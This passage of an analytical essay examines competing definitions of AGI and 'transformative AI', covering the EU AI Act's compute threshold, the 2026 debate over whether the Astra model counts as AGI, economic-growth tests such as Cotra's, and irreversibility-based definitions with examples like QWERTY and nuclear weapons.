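The difference matters under the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Regulators presume that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the example above, only the larger training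 run would trigger these duties.

Computing power is easy to measure, but lawmakers care about it only as a sign of what a model can do. Maas calls it a potentially unstable proxy, and an earlier threshold based on computing power did prove unstable. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can change the Act's threshold and can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

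AI companies can test their own models, so their safety policies can set thresholds directly on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. The "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development.

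One of the framework's thresholds comes close to measuring consequences. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it speeds up OpenAI's research enough that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. A company can measure the pace of its own research fairly directly, but a government would find it much harder to measure how much one model had sped up the whole economy.

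### Has AGI arrived?

AGI's two criteria, the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them, have led to public disagreement over whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company released Astra. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said this was his personal belief and left users to decide whether the model qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived". He had made a similar announcement earlier that year, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026).

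Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester, a consultancy, reported in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). Huang clearly had one, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

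An interested party can still be right, so it makes more sense to compare Astra with definitions that others wrote before it existed.

On DeepMind's scale, the usual meaning of AGI best matches the Competent level. Morris and colleagues said no public system had reached that level, a judgement they made about the models of 2023 and kept in a 2025 revision. Astra is far stronger than those models. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI can operate a computer.

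But the rule is about most cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of them. A system that was superhuman at 50 out of 100 tasks and no better than an unskilled person at the other 50 would be only Emerging AGI. If it then reached the level of a median skilled adult at one more task, it would become Competent AGI, so the rating can depend on which tasks are on the list. The leading models of 2026 still fell short of professionals at certain freelance and office work, which is some evidence against calling Astra Competent.

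Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a different part of the scale, its treatment of generality as a yes-or-no matter, and propose five degrees instead. This seems right, and it suggests that no natural line separates an AGI from a system that is almost general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten areas of human cognition, based on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each area contributes up to 10 percentage points to a system's score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

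The paper acknowledges that equal weights are debatable. A system with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would forget everything it learned on the job. It would fail this definition but might pass DeepMind's, depending on how strictly one applied the requirement that a general system can learn new tasks.

Memory also affects the result that did most to start the September argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. People who count that software as part of the system will rate Astra much higher than people who don't. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

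Marcus prefers another test. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* and some of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some force, but it doesn't help Huang's case, because Huang named no test.

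Forrester concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent". It counts AI that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision as AGI, though most other writers would hesitate to call that general.

Definitions explain much of the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper checks this claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based purely on performance supported it. DeepMind's levels, the ten areas of cognition and tests of how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 may since have changed the result for the learning tests, but the general point doesn't depend on any one model. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence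 about what AI can do won't end the dispute, because people disagree about what should count as intelligence.

### Does "transformative" avoid the quarrel?

The term "transformative AI" avoids part of this problem. To decide whether AI has been transformative, nobody has to choose between the median adult and the best expert as the benchmark, or settle whether external software counts as part of a model. It is also harder to claim that AI has been transformative right after a product launch. If Huang had made that claim three days after a release, he would have had no evidence of it in economic output or life expectancy.

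But people can also disagree about effects. Aguilera Briones could not reach a verdict under economic definitions of AGI without evidence that AI was actually replacing labour, and a claim of transformation needs even more such evidence. Someone has to measure the change, judge whether it is large enough and work out how much of it AI caused. Companies also have a commercial interest in the word "transformative". Consultants were applying it to AI in 2018, and a chipmaker gains as much from it as from "AGI".

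Some of these disagreements are easier to settle because statisticians already measure output, wages and life expectancy without needing a theory of intelligence. But they can't say how to weigh one effect against another. If AI tripled the world's output and also ended democracy in most countries, people could agree on every figure and still disagree about how large the change was.

Todd likes the term "transformative AI" because it picks out what matters most about AI, but he points out that people can't use it to work out which systems will be transformative. Forecasters still have to predict what AI will be able to do, so they also need terms for abilities. Todd suggests naming the particular ability, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work, instead of arguing about whether it amounts to AGI.

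## Economic growth as the measure

Governments measure economic output more regularly than anything else AI might affect. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed Karnofsky in comparing it to the Industrial Revolution. She defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory, and measured that impact by the growth of gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year.

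### A tenfold acceleration

By Cotra's rough figures, gross world product grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% a year after 1850, so growth became ten times as fast. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year. Another tenfold acceleration would bring that to 20–30%.

Doubling times make these rates easier to picture. After t years of growth at a constant annual rate g, an economy is (1 + g)^t times its original size. It has doubled when this factor equals 2, so the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

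| Annual growth | Years to double |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 1% | 70 |
| 3% | 23 |
| 20% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 |

Even at the lower end of Cotra's range, the world economy would more than double within four years. She acknowledged that this was an extreme standard and noted that most economists think even 6% growth is implausible this century.

The threshold is so high because Cotra divided one growth rate by the other. Subtracting them would put the Industrial Revolution's effect at 0.9 percentage points, which AI could match by raising world growth from 3% to 3.9%. The world economy would then double every 18 years instead of every 23, a change few people would compare to the Industrial Revolution. Dividing makes more sense if what matters is how quickly people's circumstances change, but it is a choice, and it accounts for most of the gap between Cotra's threshold and ordinary economic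 forecasts.

Cotra also specified that the growth rate is the one that would follow if people used the AI everywhere it was profitable. Suppose AI could do a country's bookkeeping at a tenth of the present cost, but most firms kept their bookkeepers out of habit. Cotra's test includes the growth those firms are giving up. It excludes uses that would lose money, so the imaginary office AI that costs $5,000 an hour would add very little.

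This condition stops slow adoption from disqualifying a powerful technology, but nobody can observe the growth rate it refers to. If the world economy grew by 25% a year because of AI, the threshold would clearly have been crossed. If it grew by 4%, people could argue indefinitely about how much faster it would have grown with wider use. They would also have to decide how long to allow for building the power stations and robots that wider use requires. Cotra's definition, like Karnofsky's work condition, is therefore partly about what AI could do, whereas Karnofsky's rough definition requires the transition to happen.

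### A lower threshold based on productivity

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a less demanding standard. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary, the paper defines transformative AI as AI that increases total factor productivity growth by at least three to five times historical averages. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital used do not account for. It rises when the same workers and machines produce more.

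The percentage this definition requires depends on the historical average chosen. If total factor productivity normally grows by about 1% a year, a reasonable round figure for the United States, the threshold is 3–5% a year. Output per worker would grow faster, because a richer economy also buys more machines. In the standard growth model, if a third of income goes to the owners of capital, output per worker eventually grows one and a half times as fast as total factor productivity. That gives 4.5–7.5% a year, or a doubling every 10 to 16 years.

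Labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grows faster because it includes the effect of extra machines. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports that US labour productivity grew by an average of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since then. Three to five times those rates would be 6.9–11.5% and 4.8–8%, respectively. All of these figures are far above anything the United States has sustained, but well below 20%.

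### How automation could speed up growth

Economists who expect AI to speed up growth usually start from the scarcity of some input. In a 2024 research summary, Korinek points out that land was the scarce input before industrialisation, since a growing population had to live off the same fields. Machines and factories then multiplied, labour became scarce, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots could replace workers, firms could multiply labour too.

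Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models that follow from this idea. They revised the paper in 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They use "transformative AI" more narrowly than Karnofsky does, to mean AI that makes machines such good substitutes for workers that machines can drive growth on their own.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, they could run more than 50 million virtual researchers two years later.

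Reinvestment could then keep growth going, because the machines could build more machines. A technical note by Coefficient Giving gives the formula for an economy in which machines do all the work and nothing else is scarce:

growth rate = sq − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest in new machines, q is the value a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ (delta) is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents a year, the economy grows by 5%. For the economy to grow by Cotra's 20%, a dollar's worth of machines would have to produce $1.25 a year, and for 30% it would have to produce $1.75. If people invested half of output instead, 50 cents would be enough for 20% growth.

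Full automation alone doesn't guarantee explosive growth. The machines have to be very productive for their cost, or people have to save far more than they do now. But if the machines also improve every year, the growth rate keeps rising. In Trammell and Korinek's example, robots double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

Natural resources could slow growth after full automation, since nobody can manufacture land. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the rate of technological improvement divided by the share of income that goes to inputs people can't multiply. Today the main such input is labour, which receives about two thirds of income, so if technology improves by 1% a year, growth is about 1.5%. After full automation only natural resources would be left, and their share is currently below 5%. With the same rate of improvement, growth would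 be 20% a year if their share were 5%, but only 10% if it rose to 10%.

This example also shows that Cotra's standard can be easier to meet than the productivity test. Total factor productivity grows by 1% a year both before and after automation, because the extra growth comes from accumulating machines. This economy would reach Cotra's 20% and still fail the productivity test. Anyone using that test would have to treat self-replicating robots as something other than ordinary capital, or miss one of the most dramatic effects AI could have.

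Automating research has a less certain effect than automating production, because new ideas tend to become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that research effort has to double about three times for technology to double once. Suppose AI did all the research, and each doubling of technology allowed society to run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then grow too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so each doubling would take longer than the one before.

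In some fields the returns to research are much better. The efficiency of semiconductors doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast, so one doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of efficiency. For software, Trammell and Korinek also infer more than one doubling for each doubling of effort. With returns like these, automated research could speed itself up, and each doubling would take less time than the last.

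They add that the historical numbers may not apply to AI. Many copies of the best model might do better research than a large workforce of mixed ability. But AI may need information that comes only from running factories and selling products, and that information would accumulate no faster than the economy grew.

Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which improvements in both hardware and software increase the number of virtual researchers. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes Davidson's 2026 work as identifying the demanding conditions under which automating AI research leads to explosive growth. Even without explosive growth, faster research could still speed up growth by hastening the development of robots that automate production.

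### Why bottlenecks could prevent it

The case against expecting explosive growth relies on recent history. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

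Charles Jones explains this with what economists call weak links. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published his article, gives the standard illustration. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. In an economy, tasks that nobody can speed up limit the value of speeding up the rest.

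How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and people keep the other half. Let A be the output of AI's tasks, H the output of the human tasks and Y total output. If the two halves have equal weight and the elasticity is ½, then:

1/Y = ½ × 1/A + ½ × 1/H

This is the formula from Growiec and colleagues with ω = −1, applied to tasks. A and H both start at 1, so Y is 1. If AI then makes A unlimited, 1/A falls to zero and 1/Y falls to ½, so total output only doubles.

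So far, though, the people whose work AI took over are idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, H rises to 2. Then 1/Y is ¼, and output is four times its original level.

Over ten years, a doubling amounts to growth of 7.2% a year and a quadrupling to 14.9%. Adding ordinary growth of 3% raises these figures to 10.4% and 18.3%, so even the quadrupling falls just short of Cotra's threshold. The same quadrupling over five years would amount to 32% a year and easily exceed it. In both cases growth would fall back afterwards, because the gain happens only once. A test based on a growth rate therefore also needs a minimum duration.

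Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the US economy. If some tasks account for a share s of GDP and AI makes their output unlimited while nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of ½, free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. Cognitive work is a bigger prize. Jones and Tonetti assume that it earns half of all wages, or a third of GDP, and they prefer an elasticity of 0.3. On those assumptions, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by about 19%, which would be 1.75% a year over a decade.

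That result depends heavily on the elasticity. At ½ the gain is 50%, and at ¾ output more than triples. At 1 or above, output becomes infinite, because no particular task is essential. The calculation leaves out any benefit from cognitive workers moving to other jobs, which doubled the final output in the simpler example.

Jones and Tonetti support the idea of weak links with historical evidence. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines doing them kept improving, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost. Machines apparently helped most by spreading to new tasks. The estimate is shaky, however, because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks people had automated in each period, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

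Long-run growth depends mainly on whether machines can eventually do every essential task. If they could, growth would explode. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and comforting a patient with dementia as examples of tasks that people may keep for decades. If 5% of tasks always needed people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, unlimited output on the other 95% would multiply total output about 3.6 times. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

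Trammell and Korinek think machines probably could do everything. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they argue that machines with all of people's abilities could also do any new tasks people invent. This answers the argument from history, since no earlier technology could replace people in general, but it doesn't show that such machines are close.

### Forecasts from under a tenth of a point to 30%

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth reaches only 2.5% in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but growth in the model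 would pass Cotra's threshold before that point.

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to the paper, predicts even faster growth, of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than the two economists assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

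Daron Acemoglu's estimate is at the other extreme. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, or less than about 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Neither increase would come close to tripling productivity growth.

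Such estimates depend mainly on how many tasks AI takes over and how much it saves on each. If AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%. The same method would give a much larger figure if AI did half of all tasks at almost no cost. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a forecast of limited automation over ten years, and it doesn't contradict models of the economy after full automation.

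Several forecasts fall in between. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of estimates, includes a 2023 scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and adds a lasting percentage point to annual growth, and output nearly doubles in 20 years. In the most extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. If that gain built up over four years, it would add about 7% a year, which would be exceptionally high by historical standards but only about a third of what Cotra requires.

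In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output grows more than tenfold over 20 years if transformative AI arrives within that time. That averages about 12% a year, though growth is much faster towards the end. Wages rise at first and then collapse. People could therefore end up with less to spend despite the growth, unless they owned some of the machines or received part of the proceeds.

### What has happened to GDP so far

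The effects economists had measured by 2025 were small. Trammell and Korinek cite a study from that year by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that large language models had brought only modest productivity improvements. According to Ruan, the same study found that people adopted chatbots quickly, but that this had little effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first years.

Others are more optimistic. The blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in US private non-farm businesses grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. He could win with ordinary growth, since US labour productivity grew faster than that between 1947 and 2007, by ITIF's figures.

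Trammell and Korinek also find no sign of a growth explosion in the data. Capital has not become an easy substitute for labour, and growth is not accelerating. They point out that this doesn't rule out a sudden change, because in some models AI first automates research inside a few companies and the wider economy hardly changes until late in the process. This is a fair defence of those models, but if they are right, GDP is of little use as an early warning.

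GDP also misses some of the value AI creates. In the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that official statistics leave out much of the value of free digital services and of improvements in personalised ones. Suppose a million students each stop paying a tutor $1,000 a year and use a free AI tutor that is just as good. The students are better off, but measured spending on tutoring falls by $1 billion a year. The tutors' new work and the students' new purchases may take a long time to make up the difference. Coyle and Poquiz recommend broader measures of welfare and faster data collection.

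Health could be a larger omission. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* points out that AI-based research might give the average person alive today several decades of extra healthy life. Most people would value that far more than a few percent more income, but GDP doesn't count the extra years themselves.

These measurement problems matter most when the effect is small. Growth statistics could easily miss an extra half a percentage point a year if the benefits went unmeasured, but they could hardly miss growth of 20% a year from robots building factories, because electricity use and construction would also rise sharply.

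### Is faster growth the right test?

In the comments under Karnofsky's 2021 post on forecasting, the reader who had criticised the definition of PASTA also objected to Cotra's definition, comparing two periods of 80 years. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, but became about 30 times as large between 1940 and 2020, which the reader called "The Age of the Computer". If transformation is measured by economic growth, the computer age has already been more transformative than the Industrial Revolution. Software might then qualify as transformative without any further progress in AI.

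Cotra's test avoids this conclusion because it measures acceleration. Tripling in 80 years takes growth of about 1.4% a year, which is 14 times her figure for the centuries before 1700. A thirtyfold increase takes about 4.3% a year, but that is only around four times her figure for the years after 1850, so the computer age falls well short of a tenfold acceleration. The comparison still shows how much the test depends on her choice of measure. People who lived from 1940 to 2020 saw far more economic change than people who lived from 1760 to 1840, and the slow growth before 1760 doesn't obviously make the earlier period the more profound one.

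The reader also doubted that anyone could attribute an acceleration in growth to software. Modern growth would have been impossible without computers, but it also required oil, education and trade. If growth rose tenfold while software stayed the same small share of the economy, software might be essential to the boom, but so might several other things. Cotra's definition requires software to cause the acceleration but gives no way to divide the credit. Karnofsky's original definition has the same problem, so using growth figures helps measure the size of the change more precisely but doesn't help identify its cause.

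The reader's most serious objection was that AI could remake society while growth stayed the same or even fell. If the world economy grew by just 1% a year for 150 years, it would be about four and a half times as large. In that time AI could still gradually change people's values, or help to make one set of values permanent. Many people who worry about AI care more about such outcomes than about GDP. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has similarly argued that people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up.

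Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was vague and said he wouldn't use the term in a question for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. He still thought it pointed at something important, and he hadn't seen a better way to do so. He liked Cotra's definition, and noted that she allowed in a footnote for AI that was transformative without making GDP grow as she described. The reader was not persuaded, and replied that the term was not much clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI", though people often used it as if it were.

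Cotra's footnote deals with the case of slow growth but weakens the definition. If AI can be transformative without a tenfold acceleration, then 20–30% growth is enough to show that a transformation has happened, but slower growth wouldn't rule one out. If AI changed the world completely while the economy grew 1% a year, someone would still have to judge whether the change was as profound as the Industrial Revolution.

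## Irreversible change in welfare, wealth and power

Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A radical change in any one of the three is enough, so the definition includes AI that could change who governs a country, or how long people live, without much effect on economic growth.

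### What each of the three adds

Dafoe's examples suggest what he means by welfare, wealth and power, which he doesn't define. Welfare is how well people's lives go, including their health. Wealth is what people own and can buy, and AI could make the world richer or more unequal. Power is the ability to influence or coerce others. AI could give authoritarian governments new tools of repression, or give citizens better ways to hold their governments to account.

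A change in power needn't affect welfare or wealth. One of Dafoe's examples is the security of nuclear retaliation. A country that keeps missiles on hidden submarines can deter an attack because the attacker can't destroy them all first. If a rival built an AI system that could locate every submarine, the rival could threaten to disarm the country in a single strike. That would shift the balance of power without changing anyone's income or health.

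Wealth can likewise grow without shifting power. If two rival countries each produce $10 trillion a year and AI doubles the output of both, their combined output doubles but their relative size stays the same. If AI doubles the output of only one, their combined output rises by 50% and that country's economy becomes twice the size of its rival's. Wealth can also rise while most people's welfare falls, as might happen in Korinek and Suh's model once wages collapse.

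The abstract of Dafoe's January 2018 talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, has a slightly different list, "wealth, power, and world order", which leaves out welfare. A treatment that gave everyone 20 more healthy years would radically change welfare, but it might not change wealth, power or world order very much, at least at first.

Dafoe's threshold is lower than Karnofsky's. He called changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution "revolutionary impacts", and explained in a footnote that he meant "transformative" to cover impacts of intermediate magnitude, which are larger than the reorganisation of an industry but can be smaller than a revolution. Elsewhere in the agenda he compared transformative impacts to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution".

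Dafoe thought that a broader term would let researchers learn from the many people who study AI's less extreme effects, and would keep them alert to important changes that start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. After Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, it took about ten years to get a convincing demonstration and a major funder. Dafoe also acknowledged that a broader term could distract people from the most important impacts.

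Dafoe (2022) later made a more demanding comparison, writing that AI might transform welfare, wealth and power more than the nuclear or industrial revolution did.

### Irreversibility, breadth and extremity

"Radical" is no more precise than "comparable to the Industrial Revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, tried to say what makes a change transformative. They revised the paper heavily before it appeared in a journal in 2022, and the final version uses three dimensions:

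- Irreversibility: whether anyone could undo the change in practice
- Breadth: how many aspects of life and society it affects
- Extremity: how large it is relative to the time it takes

A change is transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Its breadth and extremity determine how transformative it is.

The idea of practical irreversibility draws on *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013), a paper in ecological economics. Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system", and treats it as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how long the effects last, how much it costs to undo them, and whether something else could replace what was lost. A firm that replaces its call centre with AI can easily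 reverse the change by hiring new staff within months, whereas the extinction of a species is at the irreversible end of the scale.

Without the words "functional performance", the definition would count every change as irreversible, because no past state can be restored exactly. A school that replaced its teachers with AI and later reversed the decision might never get the same teachers back, but it could restore the teaching. Whether that counts as a full reversal depends on whether people valued those particular teachers or only the lessons.

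Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use the related idea of lock-in, in which a technology has become so widespread that switching to another is extremely difficult. Lock-in can make a change practically irreversible. A change can also become irreversible because it destroys something or spreads knowledge that nobody can take back.

Their final version distinguishes three levels:

| Level | Change that the AI could bring about | Historical counterpart | Suggested AI examples |
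|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Much better language models, AI that learns to make decisions from past data |
| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress or reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

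The middle level is far below Karnofsky's threshold. His "transformative AI" corresponds to their "radically transformative AI", while their "transformative AI" only needs to match the impact of electricity, which is barely visible on its own in Muehlhauser's chart of human well-being. So someone who says transformative AI will arrive within five years could be making either of two very different predictions.

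Later writers have mixed the two. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, quotes the definition of the middle level but uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks for its own definition. It defines transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Electricity would meet that definition as worded but fall short of the benchmarks.

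Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also assume, for practical reasons, that breadth and extremity rise together across the three levels, though they say exceptions may exist. The AI that could find every submarine might be one, since it would change warfare suddenly and enormously but might barely affect medicine, education or work. It would count as only narrowly transformative, the same level as a slow and modest change in how armies operate. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with surveillance, which could have much wider effects than its place in the table suggests if it made authoritarian rule more robust.

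The 2019 version had another dimension, fundamentality, meaning how far a change affects the basic ways people live, work and organise themselves. Its main example was the agricultural revolution. The final version drops this dimension and uses measures of progress to identify the highest level, although hardly any such measures exist for the period when farming began. Fundamentality is harder to quantify, but it seems closer to why people regard the beginning of farming as a revolution.

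### A keyboard, the power grid and the bomb

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878. Many people think its layout is worse than the alternatives, yet it has remained the most widely used for about a century and a half. Manufacturers keep making it because people already know it, so new typists learn it too.

Suppose a better keyboard layout saved 5% of typing time and took 40 hours to learn. Someone who types for two hours a day would save six minutes a day and recover the learning time in 400 days. An individual can easily switch by changing a setting on a computer, but it is very hard for a society to replace the old layout, which would still be on the keyboards in shops, schools and offices.

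QWERTY is nevertheless trivial, so irreversibility alone can't make a technology transformative. The 2019 definition excluded such cases by requiring irreversible change in an important domain or aspect of society. The final definition of the narrow level mentions only a specific domain or sector, such as warfare or education, so the keyboard would qualify if typing counts as a domain.

Switching off electricity would be physically easier than replacing the QWERTY keyboard, since a government could close its power stations within days. But water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals would stop working, and a great many people would die. The change is irreversible because undoing it would do so much harm, rather than because nobody knows how. Some people would like to live without electricity, but only governments could impose that on everyone, and they don't want to.

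A change can therefore be practically irreversible simply because people like its results. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone can accept this because they intend the term to be neutral about whether a change is good. But "irreversible" sounds like a warning, and here it also applies to improvements that nobody would want to undo.

States can dismantle nuclear weapons, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that warfare will never be the same now that the world knows how to use them. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the assumption that such knowledge lasts forever. Much of what designers know is tacit: they learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. If design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified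 sense. People could build them again, but they would partly have to reinvent them.

The history of the first atomic bomb supports this argument. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

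There is also evidence against it. Nautilus describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, successfully designed one from unclassified information. However, they did not have to build it, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, as would anyone who tried again after disarmament.

The question matters for disarmament because some people hope that disarmed states could still deter each other by threatening to rebuild their arsenals. Foreign Policy In Focus cites the writer Jonathan Schell's view that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons, but also a warning from an analyst named Ford that a state may find it very hard to relearn after a long absence. If rebuilding took ten years, the threat would not deter much. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, studies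 how to make disarmament irreversible. This would involve taking apart the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions, and letting the tacit knowledge fade.

So the weapons may be more reversible than the example suggests, but their effect on strategy probably is not, because governments would still plan for the possibility of a rival rebuilding them.

AI differs from nuclear weapons because much of a trained model's capability is stored in a file. Training the most advanced models takes tacit knowledge that could fade, but anyone with a suitable computer and ordinary software can download and run a published model. If every AI laboratory closed, the ability to make better models might decline within a generation, but copies of existing models would still work.

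### Is irreversibility the right requirement?

Suppose AI triples the world's output, doubles life expectancy and does most of people's work for 80 years. Then a worldwide movement bans it, and within a few decades life returns to roughly what it was before. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, this AI was never transformative because people undid its effects, a conclusion that would seem strange to anyone who had lived through those 80 years.

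One reason for excluding the case from the definition is that the Industrial Revolution stands out partly because its growth lasted. Permanence also matters to anyone deciding what to prevent, since people can correct a mistake they can reverse. These are reasons to record how long a change lasts, but they don't show that a huge temporary change isn't transformative. Karnofsky's definition doesn't require permanence.

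Irreversibility alone might seem enough to make a change transformative, because a small permanent change can eventually matter more than a large temporary one. With a constant population, losing 1% of everyone's well-being for a thousand years adds up to as much as losing all of it for ten.

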